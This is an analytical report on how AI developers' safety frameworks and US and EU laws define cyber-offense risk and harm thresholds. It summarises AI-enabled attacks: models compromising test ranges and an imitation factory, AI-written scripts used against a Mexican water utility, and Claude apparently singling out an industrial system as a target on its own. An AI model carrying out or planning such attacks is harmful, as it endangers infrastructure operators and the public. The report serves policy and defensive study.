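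Investigators may also find it harder to tell how skilled an attacker is. In that analysis, Anthropic found that the most dangerous users stood out by the techniques they asked for, but it expects this difference to fade as AI-enabled techniques become more common. The software that attackers build to let a model link the stages of an attack should then be a better sign of skill. The Indian Express' *Russian espionage, dissident monitoring and AI cyberattacks* similarly says that a sophisticated attack may no longer be evidence of a sophisticated attacker.

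The cases also cannot show what the attackers would have done without AI. Anthropic looks for uplift in the speed, scale and depth of an attack, but it can observe only the attack that happened. In the software provider case, the attackers took 34 hours, but there is no record of how long the same people would have taken by hand.

An attacker's history gives a rough idea of what they could have done without AI. If the Russian group was Midnight Blizzard, it was already capable of the SolarWinds campaign in 2020, before models like these existed, so AI may have saved it labour without giving it much new ability. The British ransomware seller has no comparable record, and without Claude might have sold nothing or resold someone else's ransomware to the same customers.

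## Is it enough that attacks become cheaper and more numerous?

If AI mostly saves attackers labour, as it may have done for the Russian group, it adds harm by letting them attack more often, even if each attack is no different from before. A definition can include this increase in attacks as a hazard in itself, or it can be limited to kinds of attack that nobody has seen before.

In version 2 of OpenAI's framework, the High level is for models that "significantly increase existing risk vectors", and the Critical level is for a "qualitatively new threat vector". The strictest measure, a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, applies only at Critical.

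There is a decent argument that novel attacks are worse than a greater number of familiar ones. Firms have had years to get used to ransomware, and many have backups, insurance and someone to call, but nobody has prepared for an attack without precedent. Defining cyber offense by novelty also avoids the problem that almost any useful software makes some crime cheaper. Email and machine translation, for example, must have made fraud much easier. A definition based on scale therefore needs a threshold for how much cheaper or more numerous attacks become, or it will cover nearly all useful software.

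On the other hand, a firm that loses its files is harmed just as much by an old method as by a new one. If ordinary attacks become common enough, they can do more total damage than a rare, sophisticated one.

### OpenAI's "net new" test

OpenAI's "net new" test compares an outcome with what was possible using the tools of 2021. The description of the outcome includes the scale, the attacker and the cost. "Criminals lock a hospital's files" fails the test because criminals were doing that before 2021, but "Three amateurs lock the files of 500 hospitals in a week for $10,000" would probably pass.

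So the result depends heavily on how detailed the description is. If a model cuts the price of a phishing campaign from $1,000 to $900, a $900 campaign is literally new. The test has no minimum size for a change, so it can't separate a large change from a trivial one without OpenAI's other criteria. One of these requires severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

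Scaled attacks fit less well with another criterion, which requires the harm to be "instantaneous or irremediable". This means that people feel the harm at once or that nothing feasible can prevent it once the outcome has occurred. A blackout fits that description better than a gradual doubling of ransomware over a year, which gives defenders time to respond. OpenAI still tracks cyber, and its High level is explicitly about volume, so OpenAI presumably reads the criterion loosely or has very fast campaigns in mind.

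### Attackers, attempts, success and damage

The usual way to estimate the harm from a type of attack is to multiply four numbers:

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 200 gangs each make 50 attempts a year, 10% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $100,000. The gangs make 10,000 attempts, succeed 1,000 times and do $100 million of damage. If a model lets every gang make ten times as many attempts, the damage rises to $1 billion. Each success still costs the victim $100,000, and no attack uses a new method.

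| Definition | Does it register the change? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's High, April 2025 | Probably: a bottleneck to scaling has gone, though the targets may be too weak for OpenAI's example |
| OpenAI's Critical | No: the methods are old |
| Google's critical level | Only if losses from separate attacks count together and $900 million more is "severe" |
| A threshold for new exploits, such as Amazon's | No: the gangs need none |
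| A rule that counts damage one incident at a time | No: each incident is small |

Google DeepMind's first framework would have captured the change most directly, because it had a level for making opportunistic attacks much cheaper. OpenAI's High threshold probably captures it too, but at a point where the damage is far below what OpenAI considers severe harm. In this example, causing even $100 billion in damage would take a thousand times the original number of attempts.

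The formula also shows why people worry more about the quantity of attacks than their quality in this kind of crime. A 10% success rate can rise at most tenfold, to 100%, but the numbers of attackers and attempts have no such limit in theory.

Giving every success the same cost is less realistic. The 2024 ransomware attack on Ascension, a US healthcare company, probably cost up to $1.6 billion, according to a deputy health secretary quoted in The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025*. If one success in 10,000 turned out like that, the gangs in the example would cause such a disaster about once a decade before the change and about once a year after it, and it would then cost more than all their other attacks put together. A large enough number of attacks will include some disasters, so someone who cares only about catastrophes still has a reason to count attempts.

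### What experts expect AI to change

The invented gangs resemble those in a real risk model. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack for the research organisation SaferAI. The model of ransomware against small and medium-sized firms starts with 200 gangs of about ten people each, who hope for an average ransom of around $100,000.

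In the model, a gang without AI has a 60% chance of getting in, then a 50% chance of running its malicious code, 70% of gaining higher privileges, 65% of moving through the network and 80% of doing the damage. Each figure assumes the previous step succeeded, so multiplying them shows that at most about 11% of attempts succeed. About 30% of victims then pay, so roughly 3% of attempts bring in a ransom.

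To estimate what AI would change, the researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The experts gave estimates for AI at several levels of skill, discussed their answers and estimated again. Doing this for all nine kinds of attack would have taken too much of their time, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts for the kinds of attack the real experts did not cover.

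In seven of the nine models, the AI of late 2025 increased expected losses. Expected losses fell in the other two, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large firms, where the simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder attackers. Murray and colleagues suspect that part of this fall is an artefact, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates and so cut off the worst outcomes.

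None of the four factors dominated across the models. The number of attempts, which accounted for all of the change in the invented example, was never the largest driver. The simulated experts thought gangs would hold back because more attacks attract more police attention and need more infrastructure. Some of the human experts had similar doubts. They also pointed out that technical skill isn't the main obstacle to joining the ransomware business, since one large operation had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin from newcomers. Others argued that finding flaws and writing exploits take up most of a gang's time, and that AI could drastically reduce this work.

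The simulated experts may well have been too cautious. On the ransomware model that both they and the human experts estimated, their probabilities were within 6% of the human figures on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human figure for the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated one. With a range that wide, the models are better for showing where people disagree than for predicting losses, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The "current" AI in the study also solved only 55% of the Cybench tasks that its developer ran, and many puzzles of this sort are too easy to test later models.

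*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the research centre GovAI, looks at damage that arrives all at once. It surveys a small group of cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters about worms that spread by themselves and destroy data, as WannaCry and NotPetya did in 2017. The main obstacle to building such a worm is developing an exploit that gives high privileges on widely used software and spreads without anyone clicking. In a scenario where AI makes that ability widely available, the respondents' median estimate of expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Their median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled.

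These estimates are as uncertain as SaferAI's, and GovAI describes its survey as a pilot. They do show that a catastrophic attack need not be new in the ordinary sense. A second NotPetya would have an obvious precedent, but it could still pass the "net new" test if a moderately skilled gang released it, because the attacker would be new.

### What it costs to find a flaw

The most quoted cost figure comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. *SoK* (2026), an academic analysis of the contest, describes how teams built systems that had to find and repair flaws in real software without human help. DARPA reports that the average cost per task at the August 2025 final was about $152, and contrasts this with the hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay people for reporting flaws.

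DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines the $152 figure as the cost per successful task, not per flaw. A task could be proving that a flaw existed, repairing it, assessing a report about it, or submitting a bundle of such results. Several teams could also succeed at the same task. The teams spent $359,000 in all and found 54 planted flaws and 18 real ones. That is about $5,000 per distinct flaw, including the cost of repairs and of work duplicated across teams.

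The reported patch rate is also easy to misread. DARPA reported that teams found 86% of the planted flaws and patched 68% "of the vulnerabilities identified". ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*, from the health research agency that helped run the contest, lists 54 flaws found and 43 patched across 63 challenges. The 68% is therefore a share of all 63, and teams patched about 80% of the flaws they found. The stage presentation used a total of 70, which lowers the rates to 77% found and 61% patched. With either total, the systems had improved greatly since the semifinal a year earlier, when they found 37%.

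By April 2026, the search had become cheaper still. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a thousand runs of Anthropic's model on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The runs cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings, including a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but, as Carlini and colleagues note, nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. If "several dozen" means about forty, each finding cost roughly $500 on average. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a program that handles video, cost about $10,000.

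These are Anthropic's own figures, and they leave out the specialists who check the model's reports. A finding may also be of little use to a criminal. The old OpenBSD flaw lets an attacker crash a machine but not take it over, and Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg flaw they describe would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

The best recent figure for the cost of a complete attack is AISI's median of $168 for a successful run on its hardened range. This covers only the use of the model. A real gang also has to rent servers, negotiate with victims, launder money and avoid arrest.

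Cheaper attempts also change which victims are worth attacking. If an attempt costs $5,000 and succeeds one time in ten, a gang spends $50,000 on average for each success and loses money on any victim who would pay less. If the cost falls to $500 at the same success rate, victims who would pay just over $5,000 become profitable. There are far more small firms than large ones, so the number of attacks could rise sharply even as the average loss falls. Under a definition based on the size of each attack, the problem would then appear to be shrinking.

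### Whether defence scales as well

All these estimates would be too high if defenders improved at the same rate. In the example with 200 gangs, ten times as many attempts would do no extra damage if better defences cut the success rate from 10% to 1%. Murray and colleagues don't model such improvements.

Carlini and colleagues argue that defenders will eventually have the advantage. They compare AI with fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge amounts of random input to make it crash. Fuzzers did help attackers find flaws, as people had feared, but developers now rely on them to test important software. Developers can also run a model on new code before release, when no attacker has seen it. Carlini and colleagues accept that attackers could have the advantage at first, particularly if AI companies release their models carelessly.

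This argument holds only if defenders find flaws before attackers do. In April 2026 they had a head start, because Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected companies and open-source developers before anyone else. According to Anthropic, the model had already found flaws in every major operating system and web browser. But some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. As Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes, they pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same month, matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. If they are right that Mythos Preview wasn't exceptional, defenders had a shorter head start than Anthropic's plan implied.

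It also matters whether attackers and defenders find the same flaws. If they do, each repair removes a flaw that attackers could have used. Repairs help much less if a large program has thousands of flaws and each side finds a different few dozen. In DARPA's contest, the software's maintainers had independently found and fixed one of the 18 real flaws at about the same time. That is weak evidence of overlap, though two attackers using the same model would presumably overlap more.

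Defenders gain little from finding a flaw first until someone fixes it. When Carlini and colleagues published their results, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found. The figure was bound to be low after about a month of testing, and Anthropic was sending reports slowly to avoid overwhelming the volunteers and firms handling them. Even so, finding flaws had become much faster than repairing them.

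Publishing a patch then creates a new danger, because attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, warns that attackers can exploit a disclosed flaw while thousands of organisations are still updating their systems. A 2023 report by the NCSC and the UK's National Crime Agency, which Murray and colleagues quote, found that an exploit is usually circulating on criminal forums within a week of a patch's release. Organisations take much longer to install patches. An ARPA-H official put the average at 60 to 90 days in most sectors and 491 days in healthcare, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*.

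Rough arithmetic suggests that defenders could gain more from AI than attackers, provided they install patches faster. A firm that installs a patch after 75 days, when criminals have had an exploit since day 7, is exposed for 68 days. If AI cuts the time to write the exploit to one day, the exposure grows only to 74 days. If the firm installs the patch after 14 days, its exposure falls to 13 days even against the faster attackers. Installing patches faster isn't mainly a coding problem. The systems in DARPA's contest wrote a patch in 45 minutes on average, but a hospital may still have to test it on old equipment and find a time when it can switch a system off.

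The balance between attack and defence will therefore differ between targets. A browser maker that updates its users automatically might gain from the same model that leaves hospitals worse off. OpenAI's High level can't reflect this, because it describes only what a model can do. Google's expected harm could reflect it in principle, but someone would have to estimate how quickly hospitals install patches as well as how well the model writes exploits.

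Faster patching also doesn't stop attackers from using stolen passwords. In a 2025 survey by the security company Sophos, which Murray and colleagues cite, exploited vulnerabilities were the root cause of 29% of ransomware incidents at firms with 100 to 250 employees, and compromised logins were the root cause of 30%. Even if AI removed every flaw from these firms' software, ransomware gangs would still have the logins and could use AI to try them on many more firms.

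## Should attacks on critical infrastructure form a tier of their own?

A gang that tries stolen passwords on thousands of organisations will eventually get into a hospital or a water company. The break-in may be identical to one at a furniture shop, but the consequences can be much worse. A safety framework could therefore give attacks on critical infrastructure their own tier, with a lower threshold or stricter safeguards than for other cyberattacks.

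### What the law counts

US law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. Government policy divides it into 16 sectors. These include energy, water, dams and nuclear power, but also banks, information technology and "commercial facilities", which covers shopping centres, casinos and stadiums.

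The EU's AI Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from a 2022 directive on the resilience of critical entities. Under the directive, infrastructure is critical if it is necessary for a service crucial to society, the economy, public health and safety, or the environment. The directive covers 11 sectors, including banking, public administration, food and space. National governments then choose which operators in those sectors count as critical, which narrows the list considerably.

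A tier based on the American sectors would include a lot of ordinary cybercrime, since ransomware at a dentist's surgery would count as an attack on healthcare. The statutory test would exclude nearly every attack so far, because hardly any has had a debilitating effect on a whole country.

Critical infrastructure is also different from operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical processes. A bank is critical infrastructure even though it doesn't run industrial machinery. Attacks on OT can also do physical damage outside critical infrastructure. Hackers in France manipulated supermarket refrigeration systems to spoil food and start fires, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, but no single supermarket is critical to a country. People who want a separate tier are usually worried about physical damage, which the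 legal lists of critical infrastructure don't track very well.

### How operational technology differs from an office network

A failure in operational technology (OT) may flood a street or stop a turbine, while a failure in an office system deprives people of information or the use of it. Plants also keep their equipment for decades, and many industrial controllers execute any command they receive without checking who sent it. In a survey by the US consulting and defence firm Booz Allen (2026), 56% of respondents named old OT that can't support modern security controls as one of the two biggest obstacles to tighter access checks. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka saldırı planlarında başarılı hale geldi* points out that even a failed attack can halt operations, because industrial systems handle unexpected traffic poorly.

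Interrupting a plant's operation can be fairly easy, but damaging the plant in a chosen way is much harder, because the attacker has to know which valve matters, what pressure is dangerous, and how the operators will react. Many hazardous processes also have a separate safety system that shuts them down when a reading passes a limit. Some protections, such as a spring-loaded relief valve, contain no computer to hack.

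Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes the security company Kaspersky's review of recent incidents. The attacks that reached machinery differed mainly in how well the attackers understood it, and Kaspersky's researchers thought many attempts looked "timid, lazy, or clumsy". At a food plant, for example, attackers changed the central controller's login details and locked the operators out, which is a nuisance but requires no knowledge of how the plant makes food.

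If a lack of process knowledge holds attackers back, it is an "existing bottleneck" of the kind that OpenAI's High threshold refers to. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, an older study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expected machine learning to help mainly attackers who were already skilled. They could use it to model an industrial process and fail less often, while less sophisticated attackers would gain little. That was reasonable when someone had to build such a model specially, but a general-purpose model that can explain unfamiliar equipment on request might spread the knowledge much more widely.

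### An example, a worry or nothing at all

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice, gives critical systems as an example of what a large-scale, sophisticated attack might hit, and infrastructure as an example of a critical system. An attack on something else can therefore qualify as cyber offense, and an attack on a waterworks doesn't automatically qualify. The chapter also lists access to critical infrastructure as a possible source of risk. This is a separate concern, since a model that a utility has connected to its own controls could do damage without a hacker.

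OpenAI mentions "hacking military or industrial systems" as one of the catastrophes that might follow if a model reached Critical, but doesn't make it a condition for meeting that threshold. Google's current cyber threshold doesn't mention infrastructure, although the first version of its framework did. None of the three documents sets a separate level for infrastructure.

### What past attacks needed and caused

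Five well-known attacks, none of which involved today's AI models, give some idea of whether the target predicts the harm.

| Attack | What the attackers needed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, discovered in 2010 | Several zero-days and detailed knowledge of uranium centrifuges | Probably about 1,000 centrifuges destroyed |
| Ukraine's grid, December 2015 | Phishing, stolen logins and months of preparation | About 225,000 customers without power for up to six hours |
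| Ukraine's grid, December 2016 | Malware that could give commands to grid equipment directly | Part of Kyiv without power for about an hour |
| Triton, Saudi Arabia, 2017 | Long access to the plant, knowledge of its safety controllers and a zero-day in them | Unplanned shutdowns, no injuries |
| Colonial Pipeline, United States, May 2021 | A password for a remote-access account without multi-factor authentication | Pipeline closed for about five days, fuel shortages |

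Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing operators normal readings. Both Stuxnet and Triton required scarce hacking skill and process knowledge. Triton was probably the most dangerous of the five, because the attackers interfered with the system meant to prevent explosions and toxic gas leaks. Their own mistakes seem to have triggered the shutdowns that led to their discovery.

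The two attacks on Ukraine's power grid show that a more advanced method doesn't necessarily do more harm. In 2015, the attackers took over operators' computers and switched off the power by hand. A year later, they had software that could do the switching, but the blackout was shorter. The security company Dragos later argued that the 2016 attackers had tried but failed to disable protective equipment and cause lasting damage. In both years, Ukrainian crews restored the power by operating equipment manually, which might have been harder on a more automated grid.

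The Colonial Pipeline attack is a problem for a tier based on OT. The pipeline carried nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The ransomware gang DarkSide encrypted data on the company's office systems, and the company shut the pipeline down to contain the attack. Investigators found no evidence that the gang had reached the pipeline's controls. A tier limited to attacks on OT would therefore exclude the incident that disrupted the most people. Extending the tier to any attack on an infrastructure company would include Colonial, but also many break-ins that didn't interrupt any service.

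The target alone is thus a poor predictor of harm. None of the five attacks is known to have killed anyone, and none came near OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. NotPetya, which the US government estimated had cost about $10 billion, did most of its damage through ordinary company computers. But five famous cases are a small and unusual sample, and in at least two of them the attackers apparently failed to achieve their aim. The cases are evidence that serious physical attacks have been difficult, but weaker evidence that such attacks would be harmless if they became easy.

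Attackers already appear able to cause smaller physical effects more often. In the six months before October 2026, they disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing pressure loss and flooding, and put a British gas-turbine plant out of action for four days, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). Nobody has publicly attributed these attacks to AI.

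### Models in simulated plants

AISI has a cyber range for industrial attacks called "Cooling Tower". Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that it involves a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, compared with 32 steps for AISI's corporate range, "The Last Ones". Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower in April 2026. AISI cautioned that this didn't necessarily show the model was weak at attacking operational technology (OT), because it had got stuck on the range's ordinary IT sections.

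A month later, a newer version of the model finished "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts, the first completions by any model. By the simple formula for a chain of steps, that would mean about 84% reliability per step, compared with about 98% for the same version on "The Last Ones". The steps on the two ranges may differ in size, but "Cooling Tower" clearly wasn't easier, even though it has fewer steps. Like the corporate range, it was small and undefended, and the model started with access to the network.

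The obstacle that stopped the April model is now less of a barrier. In December, OpenAI's Astra models repeatedly took over AISI's hardened corporate range. That range contains no industrial equipment, and Help Net Security notes that it also lacks the legacy clutter of a real network, so the result doesn't show that the models could damage a plant. But it suggests that the office systems in front of a plant may no longer delay them for long.

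Booz Allen published a more realistic test on 6 October 2026. It built an isolated imitation of a factory in Virginia, with hundreds of devices, real controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm. The operators told the models which parts of the network they could attack and gave general directions, but no technical documents or source code. The models reached all eight objectives. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another, a model gained administrative control of the arm and moved it.

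The models mostly used default passwords and the equipment's own commands. They also recovered from mistakes. One altered the wrong version of an operator's display, then worked out which version the control room was using and changed that one. Firewalls and separate network zones slowed the models or blocked some actions, and a local setting on one motor prevented a remote start. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) adds that a person had to approve every exploit and every action with a physical effect.

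Because of these approvals, the test doesn't show a fully autonomous attack, although a criminal could presumably give them too. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion piece, lists other limits. Booz Allen chose the objectives and the environment, did not name the models, and nobody has independently replicated the results. Booz Allen also sells cyber defences. Causing an explosion would be much harder than moving a robotic arm, because the attacker would have to defeat safety systems and know which movement is dangerous.

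An earlier experiment suggests that AI models could already speed up this sort of work in 2025. That summer, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, had Claude Sonnet 4 re-enact attacks on a model of a water treatment plant. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* gives PNNL's estimate that this took three hours instead of several weeks, and AFCEA, an association for defence technology, reports that the sequences had more than 100 steps. The purpose was defensive. The team reconstructs a reported attack, tests it against the defences and improves them if necessary (PNNL, 2026). The researchers gave Claude ready-made tools for some actions, so it didn't have to do everything itself. When one tool failed, Claude substituted another known technique.

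Attack planning is easier to test than action, but the results are harder to interpret. The security company Frenos gave ten unnamed models information about industrial systems and asked for attack plans. Three commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts. The best foreign open-weight model did so in 36.2%, and the best American open-weight model in 5.2%. But the top models' rates of "full success" were only 17.9% to 31.9%. Some plans left out critical steps or assumed access that the attacker didn't have. A plan with a missing step might still help an expert who could fill the gap, but it could be useless to a beginner.

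All of these tests measure the ability to find and command equipment more than they measure process knowledge. *Dragos OT CTF 2025*, by Alias Robotics, claims that the company's own AI agent placed in the top ten in an industrial hacking contest, but solving contest puzzles doesn't show whether an agent could work out how to damage a particular plant. This omission is important because process knowledge is the ability that would best justify treating OT separately.

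### The water utility in Monterrey

The attackers who breached Mexican government organisations around the start of 2026 also got into the office network of a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area. Dragos examined 350 artefacts from the attack, mostly AI-written malicious scripts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that Claude independently identified a system connected to the utility's industrial equipment as a potentially critical target and looked for a way through. The attempt failed. Dragos found no new industrial attack techniques and no sign that the attackers had reached the controls.

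This case supports both sides. It suggests that a model can lead attackers to dangerous equipment they might otherwise have overlooked. But the operation also spread from government offices to a waterworks using much the same skills, which shows how hard it would be to classify such a model by target in advance.

Other attackers have targeted the equipment directly. In August 2026, CISA, the FBI and other agencies warned that attackers were using AI to write scripts against a common series of Siemens controllers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs*. The agencies thought the attackers were probably studying the systems to prepare for later disruption. AI help with a specific make of controller is easier to recognise as an industrial threat than help with passwords and office networks.

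### Would a separate tier help?

The best reason for a separate tier is that attacks on infrastructure, unlike data theft, can kill people directly and destroy machines that have to be replaced. A company can restore a database from a backup in hours or weeks, but a large power transformer can take a year or more to replace. Because the possible harm is so severe, a developer might reasonably want stronger safeguards even when an attack is less likely to succeed.

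A separate tier for physical effects could also fix a gap in the existing thresholds. Much of OpenAI's wording for High and Critical assumes hardened targets, but many places where a cyberattack could cause physical harm, such as small waterworks with exposed controllers and default passwords, are not hardened at all. A mediocre model might be able to flood a street and still fall short of a threshold designed around well-defended companies. The new tier could drop the requirement that targets be hardened.

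The main objection to a separate tier is that a developer rates a model before anyone has used it against a target. The ability to steal a login or move through a Windows network is equally useful against a pipeline company and a library. For a model like Astra, which OpenAI already rates Critical, an infrastructure tier would add nothing unless it also required different safeguards. For a weaker model, a tier covering every skill that might help against infrastructure would include nearly all hacking skills, making it effectively a general cyber threshold.

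This objection is strong against a tier defined by sector but weaker against one defined by ability. A developer can't know whether someone will attack a waterworks, but it can test whether a model understands industrial controllers, can work out which changes would be dangerous, and can get past safety systems in a simulated plant. Those abilities differ enough from ordinary network hacking to justify a separate test. This tier would miss attacks like the one on Colonial Pipeline, so a general threshold would have to cover them.

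The target also becomes easier to see once someone is using the model. A developer that runs the model on its own servers may notice commands meant for a power station's controllers and block them or ask for proof of permission. Target-based rules therefore make more sense for monitoring and access than for rating a model. They wouldn't stop everyone. The spies in the GTG-1002 campaign disguised their work as legitimate testing, and a developer can't monitor a model that people download and run themselves.

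Operators have to provide some of the protection in any case. Booz Allen has called for enforceable deadlines in each sector for infrastructure operators to show they are ready for AI-enabled attacks, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen*. The firm would probably profit from such a rule, but the logic is sound. A regulator knows which waterworks serves a city and can require it to take its controllers off the public internet, whichever model an attacker uses. Small utilities would need money and skilled staff to comply. In Booz Allen's survey, 37% of respondents named the shortage of people who understand both operational technology and cybersecurity as one of their two biggest problems.

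## How much death or damage do the rules require?

An attack on a waterworks might flood one street or leave a city without drinking water for weeks, so naming the target doesn't establish how much harm an attack must cause before a rule applies. California, New York and Illinois now all set the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The EU's AI Act sets no numerical threshold. OpenAI's own threshold for severe harm is far higher than the states'.

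### California's definition

Most of the duties in California's Senate Bill 53 depend on the term "catastrophic risk". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI laws, defines it as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to harm above those figures "arising from a single incident". Deaths and serious injuries count together, so 51 serious injuries are enough even if nobody dies.

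The model must also do one of three things in the incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or act "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The law does not define "cyberattack".

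The legislature therefore treated help with weapons differently from help with hacking. The law covers a model that coaches a terrorist through making a nerve agent, but not one that coaches a criminal through shutting down a hospital network, however many patients die, because a person is directing the attack. The law's preamble lists "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the catastrophic risks from malicious use, which sounds much broader than the definition that follows it. The legislature gave no reason for the difference, but it may have worried that help with hacking is too hard to tell apart from ordinary security work.

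A lot depends on "meaningful". The people behind the GTG-1002 espionage campaign approved the main steps against each target. That looks like meaningful supervision, so a billion-dollar version of the same campaign would probably fall outside the definition. A criminal who types in a goal, goes to bed and reads the results in the morning probably hasn't supervised anything. Someone who clicks "approve" at every step without reading is harder to place. The odd result is that the more attentive the criminal, the less the attack concerns this law. (The criminal is still guilty under other laws. SB 53 only decides what AI developers have to assess, publish and report.)

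The figures also have two uses. Large developers must set thresholds for catastrophic risk, which requires a forecast. A developer must also report certain incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, which can require a count of actual harm. The figures are exact only for the count. In a forecast, someone has to decide what makes a risk "material", and the law gives no probability. Developers could therefore disagree about whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $20 billion attack is negligible or the main danger of a model.

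### How the money test became narrower

An earlier draft of SB 53 instead required more than 100 casualties, or more than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* adds that the harm could arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct".

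The final law halved the number of casualties required, which makes it stricter on developers. But it also replaced "rights in money or property" with "damage to, or loss of, property" and dropped the references to schemes and courses of conduct. These two changes probably matter more for cyberattacks, because hacking causes financial loss far more often than death.

The money test was already the harder one to meet. If 50 casualties are equivalent to $1 billion, each is valued at $20 million. The US Department of Transportation has recently valued preventing a death at a little over $13 million, and preventing a serious injury at less. By that standard, an attack that does only financial damage has to be considerably worse than one that kills 51 people to count under California's rules.

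SB 1047, the predecessor to SB 53 that the governor vetoed in 2024, set a lower threshold for cyberattacks. It covered attacks on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million of damage, whether in a single attack or a series. It applied whether the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment that largely replaced it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley. Only the amended version will take effect, on 1 January 2027. The first version is still worth reading because it set a different threshold for harm.

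That version, which AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces, required death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of "damages to rights in money or property". It covered a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that, if a person did it, would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. It didn't mention cyberattacks, but serious hacking would normally qualify. The harm didn't have to come from a single incident, so a thousand attacks that each did $1 million of damage could arguably have met the $1 billion threshold.

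The first version also counted harm done by "an intervening human actor", but only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented it. This clause fits weapons most easily. Most hacking attacks with a person in charge would still have been excluded, because the model had to act without meaningful human intervention. However, the law also mentioned aiding and abetting a crime, and a lawyer could have argued from that wording that such attacks counted.

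Perhaps the largest difference was in how the law used the figure. The first version prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amending bill, as printed by the New York State Senate (2026), replaces that prohibition with duties to publish and disclose. It adopts California's numbers, single-incident rule and wording on unsupervised cyberattacks. New York gives developers less time to report than California does, 72 hours from when they reasonably believe that a reportable incident has occurred.

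Illinois' Senate Bill 315, now the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same test and a 72-hour deadline. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls its definition "virtually identical" to the other two. Illinois adds a yearly independent audit of large developers from 2028, but the auditor checks compliance with the law and so uses the same definition.

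The figure may also enter federal law. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control, and a federal judge would have to agree. Baker Botts' summary doesn't mention whether a cyberattack would have to be unsupervised. None of the federal proposals had become law by late 2026, according to Tam's *United States*.

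### The EU's serious incidents

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk by a model's reach and its possible effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage. Under the code of practice, developers set their own risk tiers.

Developers must also report "serious incidents", which are defined separately. An incident qualifies if it leads, directly or indirectly, to even one death, serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment, a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. The definition does not exclude attacks that a person directs.

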